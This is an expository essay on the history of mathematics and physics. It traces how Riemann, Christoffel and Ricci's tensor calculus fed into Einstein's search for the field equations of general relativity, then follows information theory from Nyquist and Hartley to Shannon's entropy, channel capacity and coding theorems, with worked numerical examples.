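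Rotation raised a harder problem. Suppose a disk spins so fast that its rim moves at 60 percent of the speed of light. To someone standing beside the disk, a measuring rod laid along the rim shrinks to 80 percent of its length, while a rod laid along a radius keeps its length because it moves at right angles to its length. So it takes 1.25 times as many rods to go round the rim, and people on the disk measure a circumference about 3.93 times the diameter instead of 3.14. If they may also regard themselves as at rest in a gravitational field, then gravity can change the geometry of space. The historian John Stachel called the disk the "missing link" in the history of general relativity, though Einstein left little record of this stage of his thinking.

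Rotation also shows up in the algebra. In special relativity, the separation *ds* between two neighbouring events is given by

*ds*² = *dx*² + *dy*² + *dz*² − *c*²*dt*².

Rewriting this in coordinates that turn with a disk at rate ω gives

*ds*² = *dx*² + *dy*² + *dz*² + 2ω(*x dy* − *y dx*)*dt* − (*c*² − ω²*r*²)*dt*²,

where *r* is the distance from the axis. Products such as *dx dt* have appeared, and their coefficients vary from place to place. A theory that treats rotation as a kind of gravity needs room for them, and a single function *c* does not provide it. At some point in 1912 Einstein therefore let every coefficient vary:

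*ds*² = Σ *g*ᵢₖ *dx*ᵢ *dx*ₖ, with *i* and *k* each running from 1 to 4.

The four coordinate differentials form sixteen products, but *dx*₁*dx*₂ is the same as *dx*₂*dx*₁, which leaves ten independent coefficients, four for the squares and six for the mixed products. These ten functions make up the metric, the formula that gives the distance between neighbouring points of a space and so determines its curvature. They replaced Newton's single gravitational potential.

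### Curvature measured from within

Einstein had seen a formula like this as a student in Zurich, in Carl Friedrich Geiser's lectures on Carl Friedrich Gauss's theory of surfaces. A surface has only two coordinates, so its formula needs only three coefficients. On a globe of radius *R*, a short step that changes the latitude by *d*φ and the longitude by *d*λ has length *ds*, where *ds*² = *R*²*d*φ² + *R*²cos²φ *d*λ². On the Earth, a degree of longitude is therefore about 111 km long at the equator but 56 km at 60° north.

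Coefficients can vary even on a flat surface, so their variation does not prove that a surface is curved. Describing each point on a flat plane by its distance *r* and direction θ from a fixed centre gives *ds*² = *dr*² + *r*²*d*θ², where the coefficient of *d*θ² varies with *r*. The corresponding formula on a globe of radius *R*, with *r* measured along the ground from the North Pole, is *ds*² = *dr*² + *R*²sin²(*r*/*R*)*d*θ².

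A circle whose radius, measured along the surface, is *r* has circumference 2π*r* on the plane and 2π*R* sin(*r*/*R*) on a globe of radius *R*. With *R* = 6,371 km and *r* = 1,000 km, these are 6,283 km and 6,257 km, so the circle on the globe is about 26 km shorter. Surveyors could measure this shortfall without leaving the ground. For fairly small circles it is close to π*r*³/(3*R*²), so they could use it to work out *R* and the curvature, which Gauss defined so that a sphere's is 1/*R*². On the spinning disk the circumference is longer than 2π*r*, as it is on a saddle, which has negative curvature.

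In an 1854 lecture, Bernhard Riemann extended Gauss's theory to spaces with any number of dimensions. Dedekind published the lecture in 1868, after Riemann's death. In an 1861 essay on heat conduction, written for a French Academy of Sciences prize competition, Riemann asked when a change of coordinates can turn a varying metric into the constant metric of flat space. He found a set of quantities, built from the metric and its first and second derivatives, that must all be zero if this is possible. They are all zero for a plane in any coordinates, but not for a globe.

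Elwin Christoffel, a professor at the Zurich Polytechnic, published the same quantities in 1869 without knowing of Riemann's essay. Cogliati (2024), in *Some remarks on the history of Ricci's absolute differential calculus*, explains that Christoffel was working on the more general question of when two metrics describe the same space in different coordinates. Christoffel showed that *n*²(*n*² − 1)/12 of the quantities are independent in *n* dimensions. A surface has only one, so a single number describes the curvature of the globe at a point. The four dimensions of space and time require twenty.

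Christoffel also found a way to take derivatives that gives meaningful results in any coordinates. Suppose a steady wind blows east over a flat plain at 10 metres per second. In coordinates that measure distance east and north, its components are 10 and 0 everywhere. In coordinates that measure distance and direction from a tower, the wind blows directly away from the tower at a point east of it, but at right angles to the line from the tower at a point north of it. The components therefore change from place to place although the wind does not. Christoffel's procedure uses the derivatives of the metric to calculate the part of the change that comes from the coordinates, then subtracts it. For this wind, the result is zero in both systems.

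Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro, a professor at Padua later known as Ricci, named this operation the covariant derivative and built a calculus around it between 1884 and 1894. Its objects are now called tensors. A tensor is a set of components, each labelled by one or more indices, that transform by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. Under this rule, if all the components are zero in one coordinate system, they are zero in every other. Two tensors that are equal in one system are therefore equal in all of them, so a law written as an equation between tensors does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

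### How mathematicians received Ricci's calculus

Felix Klein, a leading German mathematician, urged Ricci in 1895 to publish a full account of his methods. Ricci did so in 1900 with his former student Tullio Levi-Civita, in a 77-page memoir (some histories date it to 1901). Speziali reports in *Ricci-Curbastro, Gregorio* that it met with no particular enthusiasm. In 1911 a French journal printed a shortened exposition by the two men. Its editors commented that "it is only a calculus of differential covariants for a quadratic form", though they found it very interesting.

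Luigi Bianchi, then a leading Italian geometer, was even less enthusiastic in his report on Ricci's work for the Royal Prize of 1901. He wrote that in the theory of surfaces the advantages of the new methods seemed "more formal than anything else, or limited to secondary issues", and that the methods had contributed little to the most important recent advances.

Bianchi's judgment was reasonable given the examples he had. Ricci had mostly applied his calculus to ordinary surfaces, where geometers already had good methods, because he thought a well-explored field would make it easy to compare the methods. But surfaces have only one independent curvature at each point, so a system for tracking many components saves little work. Ricci's student Angelo Tonolo later said that in this field the calculus looked like "a complication of things that are simple in themselves". Its best results were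 in higher dimensions, as Bianchi admitted.

Historians disagree about how much Ricci's calculus owed to geometry. Karin Reich argued in 1994 that it grew mainly out of the algebra of invariants, and that geometry was only one of its applications. Cogliati answers that geometrical problems shaped it from the start, since Ricci came to value the covariant derivative while studying families of surfaces that cross at right angles in curved spaces. The memoir of 1900 also treated mechanics, electrodynamics, heat and elasticity, so Ricci and Levi-Civita certainly hoped that physicists would use the calculus, though they did not have a theory of gravity in mind.

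### Einstein and Grossmann in Zurich

Einstein moved back to Zurich in the summer of 1912 and turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now professor of geometry there. A classmate recalled decades later that Einstein said, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!" By Einstein's own account, he came with a precise question, whether there are differential equations for the ten functions *g*ᵢₖ that keep their form under any change of coordinates. Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, writes that Grossmann returned the next day and told Einstein he needed Riemannian geometry. Sauer, more cautiously, says we can only speculate about how their work began. In October Einstein wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained enormous respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had previously considered "pure luxury".

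Grossmann was not an expert on this kind of geometry. He had made his name with ruler-and-compass constructions in non-Euclidean geometry. But he saw that Gauss's theory of surfaces was a special case of Ricci's calculus, and that Einstein's *g*ᵢₖ were the components of a tensor. He also had to adapt the calculus, so he simplified the notation, gave the word "tensor" its modern meaning and added tensors with two kinds of index, which Ricci and Levi-Civita had not considered.

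With these tools Grossmann proved that an equation Einstein had found for the energy and momentum of matter holds in every coordinate system. This settled how matter moves in a given gravitational field. They still needed a field equation for how matter produces the field. One side would be *T*ᵢₖ, a tensor that describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, and the other a tensor built from the metric and its derivatives. The equation had to agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging, and to conserve energy and momentum. Einstein also wanted it to hold in as many coordinate systems as possible, including rotating ones.

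Einstein's attempts survive in the Zurich notebook, which contains 57 pages of research on gravity from the summer of 1912 to the spring of 1913. On one page he wrote Grossmann's name next to the tensor that Riemann and Christoffel had discovered, now called the Riemann tensor. It has four indices, but the equation needed a tensor with two, so Grossmann summed its components over one pair of indices to get what is now called the Ricci tensor. Ricci had already published it, but not in the memoir of 1900, and Sauer thinks Grossmann may have invented it independently.

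In weak fields, the Ricci tensor contains four terms with second derivatives of the metric. One of them leads to Newton's law, and Einstein wanted to eliminate the other three. He found that they vanish in coordinates that satisfy what physicists now call the harmonic condition. Conservation of energy and momentum seemed to require a second condition, and together the two conditions imply that *g*₁₁ + *g*₂₂ + *g*₃₃ + *g*₄₄ is the same everywhere. But Einstein believed that in a weak, unchanging field only *g*₄₄ varies, as in his theory of early 1912, so the sum would have to vary too.

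He tried to fix this by adding a term and arrived at a set of equations of which the first, leaving out a constant, is

Δ*g*₁₁ = *T*₁₁ − ½(*T*₁₁ + *T*₂₂ + *T*₃₃ + *T*₄₄).

The symbol Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives in the three directions of space. Apart from the notation, this is the weak-field form of the equations that Einstein published in November 1915. For matter at rest, only *T*₄₄ differs from zero, so the right-hand side is −½*T*₄₄ and *g*₁₁ has to vary near the matter. But *g*₁₁ fixes lengths in the *x* direction, so space itself would be curved around a body at rest. Einstein was convinced that such a weak field leaves space flat, and he dropped the equations. (Space near the Sun is in fact curved, and this doubles the bending of starlight that he had predicted in 1911.)

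Grossmann then showed him how to split off part of the Ricci tensor in a way that works for all coordinate changes that preserve volume. The resulting equations agreed with the weak fields Einstein expected, and in the weak-field approximation they also conserved energy and momentum. Einstein rejected them too, but published them three years later in the first of his November papers.

### The "Entwurf" theory

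Einstein and Grossmann had been starting with a tensor and checking the physics. Now they started with Newton's law and conservation of energy and momentum, and added terms until both held. They published the result in 1913 as an *Entwurf* ("outline") of a generalized theory of relativity, with a physical part by Einstein and a mathematical part by Grossmann. Everything in the theory except the field equations was independent of the choice of coordinates. They could guarantee only that the field equations keep their form under linear changes of coordinates, which do not include a change to a rotating system.

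Einstein was unhappy about this until he found an argument that nothing better was possible. He supposed that the field equations hold in all coordinates and considered a region without matter, which he called a hole. If the coordinates are changed inside the hole but not outside it, the metric is given there by new functions *g*ᵢₖ. Because the equations have the same form in both coordinate systems, these functions still solve them when the new coordinates are replaced by the old ones. The same matter outside the hole would then allow two different fields inside it, so matter would not determine gravity. But the two solutions differ only in how they assign coordinates to events. Einstein took them for different fields because he treated a point's coordinates as if they identified it independently of anything that happens there.

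The theory had other problems. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used it to calculate the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory could not fully explain. They got 18 seconds of arc per century, while the observed discrepancy was about 43. In August Besso warned that the metric of a rotating system does not satisfy the new field equations, so the theory could not treat rotation as a form of gravity. Einstein seems to have accepted this for a while, but in early 1914 he convinced himself that it could.

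In 1914 Einstein and Grossmann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Paul Bernays and derived the field equations from a variational principle, which requires the total of one quantity over space and time to stay the same, to a first approximation, when the field changes slightly. Einstein moved to Berlin that spring, and in October he published a long article with what he took to be a proof that general principles single out the "Entwurf" equations. Levi-Civita objected to some of the article's results in early 1915, but Einstein did not withdraw them. That September he rediscovered the problem with rotation. In October he saw that his proof failed, because a whole class of theories met the condition he had used to single out one.

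On 4 November 1915 Einstein presented the Berlin Academy with field equations from the Zurich notebook, based on the volume-preserving part of the Ricci tensor. He presented three more papers that month. One explained the motion of Mercury, and two changed the field equations again. The final ones are

*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = κ*T*ᵢₖ,

where *R*ᵢₖ is the Ricci tensor, *R* is a single number formed from it at each point, and κ is a constant proportional to Newton's constant of gravity. They hold in all coordinates. Einstein called the theory "a real triumph" of the methods of Gauss, Riemann, Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita, in the translation given by the University of Barcelona.

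### Why having the mathematics was not enough

Einstein had the Riemann tensor in his notebook by the winter of 1912–13, so the lack of it cannot explain why he took until November 1915 to find the final field equations. Historians have proposed several other explanations, most of them about what he thought the mathematics meant.

The oldest explanation is that Einstein did not know he was free to choose convenient coordinates when comparing his equations with Newton's law. The simplest version of this is wrong, because the notebook contains the harmonic condition. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, argue that he used such conditions in an unusual way. A physicist today imposes one for a particular calculation and then drops it. Einstein used it to remove unwanted terms and then treated the shortened equations as the law of nature, so every condition limited the coordinate systems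 in which his law held. Some of his calculations, such as those checking how a condition itself behaves when the coordinates change, make little sense otherwise.

John Norton, who worked on the notebook with them, thinks that Einstein understood the modern use all along but already believed that coordinate systems have a physical reality, the mistake behind the hole argument. Renn, Schemmel and Wazeck (2004), in *In the Shadow of the Relativity Revolution*, object that the argument first appears in August 1913. Before then Einstein was embarrassed that his field equations did not hold in all coordinates, and afterwards he told correspondents about the argument as a new discovery. If he had already been reasoning this way in the winter, he would probably have used the argument to defend his theory. This is a good objection, although Einstein could have relied on the assumption long before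 he turned it into an argument.

Renn and colleagues doubt that there was one decisive error. They think the volume-preserving equations were promising, but that Einstein could not yet work out whether they conserved energy and momentum outside the weak-field approximation. During his years on the "Entwurf" theory, he developed a variational method that also works for other field equations, which gave him a way to check. Besso noticed in June 1913 that only *g*₄₄ affects the motion of a slow body in a weak, unchanging field. Newton's law therefore does not require space to be flat, which removed the main reason for rejecting the nearly correct equations.

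Besso's result is evidence against the idea that Einstein mainly lacked mathematical technique. It required no new mathematics, and Besso wrote it down on the back of a letter to Einstein. More than two years later, when Einstein presented his paper of 4 November 1915, he still expected weak fields to leave space flat.

Historians also disagree about how Einstein returned to the right equations. The usual account is that he gave up building equations from physical requirements and went back to the Riemann tensor. Janssen and Renn think he instead changed one element of the "Entwurf" theory. He had been using ordinary derivatives of the metric to represent the gravitational field, a choice he later called "a fateful prejudice", and he replaced them with the combinations of derivatives that Christoffel had introduced. In their account, the variational method then led him to equations he recognized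 from the notebook, and he presented them to the Academy with the mathematical argument because it was shorter and more persuasive. Janssen and Renn admit that their evidence is largely circumstantial and that nearly all of Einstein's own statements fit the usual account.

Einstein and Grossmann did lack one piece of mathematics that was already in print, an identity that the left-hand side of the final field equations satisfies. This identity makes conservation of energy and momentum automatic. Bianchi, who had been unimpressed by Ricci's calculus, published its general form in 1902. Sauer notes that the identity leads directly to the right field equations. Einstein had instead assumed that conservation would restrict the coordinates in which his equations could hold.

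Greater mathematical skill might not have made the work much shorter. David Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians of his time, also looked for field equations in the autumn of 1915. Renn and colleagues report that the printer's proofs of his first paper on the subject contain a theory much like the "Entwurf", in which conservation of energy again limits the choice of coordinates. Hilbert had not checked whether this theory agreed with Newton's law. Popular accounts instead say that he found the field equations by pure mathematics at about the same time as Einstein.

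Geometry was therefore ready long before the concept that needed it, the reverse of what happened with the diagonal of the square. Einstein could not have written his final equations without the work of Riemann, Christoffel and Ricci, because any tensor formed from the metric and its first two derivatives has to be built from the metric and the Riemann tensor. But their work could not establish what coordinates mean physically or what a weak gravitational field looks like, and Einstein got both wrong when he already had the right tensors.

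### What mathematicians gained

General relativity gave Ricci's calculus the important four-dimensional application that Bianchi had missed, and it led mathematicians to re-examine the foundations. In 1917 Levi-Civita introduced parallel transport, a way of carrying an arrow along a path without turning it. For example, a traveller could carry a north-pointing arrow from the equator to the North Pole, then down to the equator along a meridian 90° further east, keeping the arrow at right angles to the path on the way down. When the traveller returns along the equator to the starting point, the arrow points east, even though nobody turned it. On a flat plane, it would have come back pointing the same way as when it started.

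The angle of the turn measures the curvature inside the loop. On a sphere it equals the enclosed area times 1/*R*². This loop encloses an eighth of the globe, which is π*R*²/2, so the turn is π/2, or 90°. Parallel transport also gives the covariant derivative a geometric meaning. To find how a wind changes between two nearby points, one carries the wind arrow from the first point to the second and compares it with the arrow there.

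Einstein's long trouble with conservation of energy also led to new mathematics. Mathematicians in Göttingen discussed the problem after 1915, and in 1918 Emmy Noether proved general theorems connecting a theory's symmetries to its conservation laws. By these theorems, conservation of energy and momentum follows because Einstein's equations hold in all coordinates.

Levi-Civita lectured on the absolute differential calculus in Rome between 1925 and 1928. In *From Differential Geometry to Relativity*, Tazzioli uses these lectures to examine how closely Levi-Civita's teaching and research on tensors, geometry and relativity were connected. By then the subject had several textbooks, including Jan Schouten's *Der Ricci-Kalkül*, published in Berlin in 1924.

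## Information and the telegraph engineers' formulas

Telegraph engineers had a usable formula for information about twenty years before anyone had a theory of it, and the formula required nothing more advanced than logarithms. By the 1920s they understood their equipment well and could improve it only slightly. Lundheim, in *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"*, suggests this is why they began to ask how fast a given line could ever carry messages.

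### Counting the possible messages

In 1924 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, looked for ways to speed up what he called the transmission of "intelligence". He considered the shape of the electrical pulses and the choice of code, as Monoskop's *Information theory* notes, and for the code he gave the approximate formula

*W* = *K* log *m*.

Here *W* is the speed, *m* is the number of current levels the sender can use, and *K* is a constant for a line that carries a fixed number of pulses per second. One pulse with four possible levels can replace two pulses with two levels each, because the two pulses allow 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Going from two levels to four therefore doubles the speed, but doubling it again takes sixteen levels. In 1928 Nyquist added that a channel can carry at most two independent pulses per second for each hertz (cycle per second) of its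 bandwidth, which is the width of the range of frequencies it lets through.

Ralph Hartley wanted a measure for comparing communication systems of every kind, including telephones and television. In a paper he presented in 1927 and published in 1928, he treated a message as a series of selections, each of which rules out alternatives. Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* quotes his discussion of a sentence about red apples, in which the last word eliminates the other colours but leaves the size of the apples open. If the sender makes *n* selections from *s* symbols, there are *s*ⁿ possible messages, and Hartley measured the information by

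*H* = *n* log *s*.

Plus' *Information and the logarithm* derives the logarithm from two requirements. A message twice as long should carry twice as much information, and two systems that allow the same number of messages should carry the same amount. Six selections from two symbols allow 64 messages, and so do three selections from four symbols. One selection from four symbols must therefore carry as much information as two selections from two, and in general a selection from *s* symbols must carry a constant times log *s*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and both systems carry 6 bits.

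Hartley's formula counts every symbol equally, however often people use it. When he published it, telegraph engineers had been saving time for ninety years by giving common letters shorter signals. In 1837 Alfred Vail, Samuel Morse's assistant, visited a print shop to see which letters the printers needed most, and the common letters got the shortest signals in Morse code.

Nyquist and Hartley also had no theory of noise. Their formulas depended on the number of signal levels a receiver could distinguish, which the engineer had to supply. Without noise, a receiver could in principle distinguish any number of levels, and the formulas would set no limit on how much could be sent. Nyquist briefly mentioned interference. Hartley thought the main obstacle was that successive pulses blur into one another, but a suitable circuit can in principle undo the blurring.

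### Shannon's entropy

Claude Shannon had degrees in both electrical engineering and mathematics. Varshney, in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, writes that he developed much of his theory at home on nights and weekends between 1940 and 1945, and published it in 1948 only after much urging from his supervisor and colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Shannon described the source of the messages by probabilities. If its symbols have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and each is independent of the others, its entropy, or average uncertainty per symbol, is

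*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ log₂(1/*p*ₙ) bits.

When all *n* symbols are equally likely, this is log₂ *n*, the same as Hartley's count. When one symbol is certain, it is zero. Consider a source with four symbols of unequal probability:

| Symbol | Probability *p* | log₂(1/*p*) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

Each symbol carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits by Hartley's count, and ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits on average by Shannon's. The code in the last column achieves this average because each symbol's code has exactly log₂(1/*p*) digits. A thousand symbols take about 1,750 binary digits instead of 2,000. The receiver needs no gaps between the codes, since none of them is the beginning of another. For example, 01100111 can only mean ACAD. Shannon proved that no code can do better on average. This code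 matches the entropy exactly because the probabilities are all powers of ½. For any other source, coding long blocks of symbols together can bring the average length per symbol as close to the entropy as one likes.

Shannon also showed that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. It must change smoothly with the probabilities, it must increase with the number of options when they are equally likely, and it must give the same total when a choice is split into stages. For instance, choosing among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is the same as tossing a coin and then, half the time, choosing again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The formula gives 1.46 bits either way. Shannon said his theory did not need this result and that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications, which is close to what Carnap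 meant by fruitfulness.

Ludwig Boltzmann had already used essentially the same formula in the physics of gases in the 1870s. Bruen (2021) notes in *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications* that some people therefore call it the Boltzmann–Shannon formula.

Symbols in real messages also depend on one another. Suppose a source sends only A and B, and repeats its previous letter nine times out of ten. Each letter makes up about half of a long message, so the entropy calculated from letter frequencies alone is 1 bit per letter. But the last letter usually predicts the next, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ 10, or about 0.47 bits. This source is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Shannon defined the entropy of such a source as the average uncertainty about the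 next symbol in each state, weighted by how often the state occurs.

Shannon used Markov chains to imitate English. Hartley's measure gives 4.75 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In 1948 Shannon estimated that about half of written English is redundant. In 1951, after asking people to guess the next letter of a text repeatedly, he lowered his estimate of the information in English to about 1 bit per character. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, cautions that English text has no exact probabilities, so a Markov chain is only a good description of the text.

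Unlike the everyday concept of information, entropy ignores what messages mean. A page of random letters has more entropy than a page of a novel. In a long 1949 commentary on Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver separated the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately from the problems of whether they convey the intended meaning and whether they affect people's conduct as intended. The theory solves only the technical problem. Weaver argued that it also mattered for the other two, but later linguists rejected the statistical models of language he had found promising.

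### Typical messages

Entropy is useful mainly because of a fact about long messages. Suppose the four-symbol source produces 1,000 symbols, each independent of the rest. By the law of large numbers, the message will almost certainly contain about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Any particular message with exactly these numbers has probability

(1/2)⁵⁰⁰ × (1/4)²⁵⁰ × (1/8)²⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰,

and the exponent is the entropy times the length. In about 95 percent of messages, the exponent is within about 50 of 1,750.

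If nearly all the probability belongs to messages that each have a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰, there are roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them. They are a tiny fraction of the 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ messages that the alphabet allows, yet the source almost always produces one of them. An engineer can therefore number these typical messages, send a message's number in about 1,750 binary digits, and use a longer code for the rest.

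The general proof is short. The logarithm of 1/probability for the whole message is the sum of log₂(1/*p*) for its symbols. Each term is *H* on average, so by the law of large numbers, the sum divided by the message's length tends to *H* as the message gets longer. Bernoulli's version of the law is enough when the symbols are independent.

With a Markov chain, one also has to know that the share of each kind of step settles to a fixed value. Shannon assumed that his sources were *ergodic*, which means roughly that every long message has the same statistics. Someone who tosses a coin once and then sends only English or only French forever is not an ergodic source, because no single message, however long, has the statistics of the mixture.

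### Noise and the best possible code

Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred at random. The line transmits less than 990 bits per second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If noise flipped half the digits, subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

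Shannon instead subtracted the uncertainty about the message that remains after the receiver sees the signal. Here that uncertainty is 0.01 log₂ 100 + 0.99 log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.081 bits per digit, so the line transmits 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits per second. When noise flips half the digits, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit per digit and the rate is zero, as it should be. The mutual information between the sent and received signals is the entropy of the sent signal minus this remaining uncertainty. The channel's *capacity* is the largest mutual information that any input source can give.

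The noisy-channel theorem states that at any rate below capacity some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that at any rate above capacity no code does. With simple repetition, by contrast, the rate must fall towards zero as errors become ever rarer. For example, if the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, errors fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the rate falls to a third. Varshney reports that people had commonly assumed a similar trade-off for noisy channels in general.

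Shannon proved that good codes exist by counting typical sequences again. Let the sender use blocks of 100,000 digits. Noise flips about 1,000 digits in each block, and it flips more than 1,160 in fewer than one block in a million. There are at most 2⁹¹²³ ways to flip 1,160 digits or fewer, so a received block has at most that many plausible originals. Now give each of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages its own block of 100,000 digits, picked at random, and let the receiver look for a message whose block differs from the received one in at most 1,160 places. The chance that some wrong message also fits is at most

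2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁹¹²³ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁷⁷.

Almost all failures therefore come from unusually heavy noise, and the sender gets 0.9 bits through per digit, close to the limit of 0.919. Longer blocks allow rates even closer to the limit, with fewer errors.

This calculation gives the average failure rate over all the ways of picking the blocks. At least one choice must do as well as the average, so a good code exists, but the proof does not identify it. Even with such a code, a receiver that compared each block with 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates would never finish. Shannon acknowledged that nobody could describe codes approaching the ideal except in rather trivial or special cases. He included a practical code by his colleague Richard Hamming, which adds three check digits to every four message digits and can correct any single error among the seven. According to Pierce, errors in computing and switching machines,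 not information theory, led Hamming to such codes. So for most channels, Shannon could state the limit and prove that codes approach it well before anyone could build them.

### The capacity of a telephone line

The result that communications engineers noticed first was a formula for continuous signals. If a channel has bandwidth *W* in hertz, the signal has average power *P*, and the noise has power *N*, is equally strong at all frequencies and follows the bell curve, then the capacity is

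*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits per second.

For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, this gives 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000 bits per second.

The derivation starts from Nyquist's limit of 2*W* independent values per second, which is 6,000 for this line. Shannon extended entropy to continuous quantities by replacing the sum with an integral. A bell curve of power *N* has entropy log₂ √(2π*eN*), the most of any distribution with that power. The received signal has power *P* + *N*, so its entropy is at most log₂ √(2π*e*(*P* + *N*)). Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves ½ log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits for each value, and multiplying by 2*W* gives the capacity. Continuous entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be negative, but these problems disappear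 when one entropy is subtracted from another.

Hartley's *n* log *s* gives the same answer for 6,000 selections per second from √1,001 (about 31.6) levels. Shannon gave a rough explanation along these lines in 1949, but counting levels does not show how to reach the capacity. If the sender used 32 evenly spaced levels at this power and the receiver read each value separately, the receiver would misread about one in twelve. Reliable transmission at close to 29,900 bits per second requires codes that spread each message over many values.

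### The other formulas of 1948

Several other people arrived at similar formulas at about the same time. Rioul and Magossi (2014) compare their derivations in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published first, in April 1948. Stanford Goldman followed in May, crediting William Tuller of MIT, and C. W. Earp in June. Tuller defended his thesis that June, but had finished the basic work by the spring of 1946. In December, the French engineer André Clavier published *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948), which used such a formula to compare pulse systems. Clavier and Shannon had spoken at the same meeting in New York in late 1947, but neither cited the other.

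These five engineers reasoned in much the same way. If the receiver can detect only changes in amplitude at least as large as the noise, a signal of amplitude *A* in noise of amplitude Δ has 1 + *A*/Δ distinguishable levels. Putting this number into Hartley's formula gives 2*W* log₂(1 + *A*/Δ) bits per second. Shannon's formula looks similar but uses a ratio of powers, and power is proportional to the square of amplitude. On the telephone line, where the amplitude ratio is √1,000, the engineers' formula gives about 30,200 bits per second, which is 1 percent too high. If the signal is only as strong as the noise, it gives 6,000 bits per second, twice the real capacity of 3,000.

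The amplitude formula is exact for a different kind of channel. According to Carmin.tv's *Shannon 100*, which summarizes a talk on the same research, this channel limits the signal's amplitude instead of its power, and its noise is uniform, so every error up to some maximum size is equally likely. The receiver can then always distinguish levels that are spaced far enough apart. Many engineers call this formula Hartley's law, but Rioul and Magossi found no mention of noise in Hartley's paper and trace the name to a 1965 textbook.

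Norbert Wiener, whose work on Brownian motion had given probability its first rigorous random process, came much closer. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he asked how much a measurement of a signal plus noise reveals about the signal, and obtained Shannon's formula from the difference of two entropies. But he did not connect it to a particular communication problem, and his work did not suggest that codes could make errors as rare as one likes. Competent people told Pierce that Wiener never learned what Shannon had done because he thought he already knew.

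Nobody combined Hartley's formula with noise for twenty years. Lundheim points out that, of the people who found capacity formulas, only Shannon and Wiener used formal arguments from probability. The others needed only mathematics that engineers already used in the 1920s. This weakens one explanation he considers for the delay, that the theory of random processes was new and few engineers at the time could have used it.

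The engineers mainly lacked experience with noise. On early telegraph lines, a weak signal faded away before noise became a problem. Vacuum-tube amplifiers, which arrived around 1910, strengthened the noise along with the signal, but engineers did not commonly speak of a signal-to-noise ratio until the 1930s. In that decade Edwin Armstrong showed that frequency modulation could reduce noise in radio by using extra bandwidth. Alec Reeves then invented pulse-code modulation, which measures a signal at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels and sends the level's number as pulses. It also uses extra bandwidth to resist noise. Once engineers had seen working systems use bandwidth this way, it was fairly natural to look for a formula containing both bandwidth and noise.

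### The mathematics behind Shannon's theorems

Shannon cited the sources of the tools he used in his theorems. He took his starting point from Nyquist and Hartley, the theory of Markov chains from a 1938 treatise by Maurice Fréchet, and the form of entropy from statistical mechanics. For continuous signals he cited the ergodic theorem, which equates averages over a long time with averages over all possibilities. George Birkhoff, John von Neumann and others had proved it around 1931. Shannon also wrote that communication theory was "heavily indebted to Wiener for much of its basic philosophy and theory". He was referring to Wiener's classified 1942 report on predicting signals and separating them from noise, which he considered the first clear formulation of communication as a statistical problem.

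Much of this mathematics made the theorems more general, but the simplest cases do not need it. The argument for a line that flips one digit in a hundred uses only counting, logarithms and the law of large numbers, so eighteenth-century mathematicians could have followed it. Markov's work of 1906 is enough for sources in which each symbol depends on the last few. Continuous signals require probabilities on sets of functions. For these, Shannon relied on measure theory without working out the details, because he thought they would obscure the main argument.

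The main thing missing for the basic theorems, then, was an idea. Hartley had asked how many messages a system can distinguish. Shannon asked what rate the best code could achieve on long messages from a random source, and he saw that he could average over random codes to prove that a good one exists. Wiener's statistical view of messages contributed to this idea, as did the practical systems that Shannon's colleagues were building.

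### Rigorous proofs

Mathematicians were slow to take an interest in Shannon's work. Joseph Doob, a specialist in random processes, complained in a 1949 review that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Kolmogorov, who came across the work in the early 1950s, was more generous. *Information without rolling dice* (2015) quotes his remark that Shannon's "mathematical intuition is remarkably precise".

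Shannon had proved the theorem about typical messages for sources that are ergodic Markov chains. In 1953 Brockway McMillan, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved it for every ergodic source with a finite alphabet whose statistics do not change over time, even if each symbol depends on the entire past. Unlike Shannon's case, this extension requires the ergodic theorem. The same year, Aleksandr Khinchin published a careful treatment of entropy in Moscow, with full proofs for coding the output of Markov sources.

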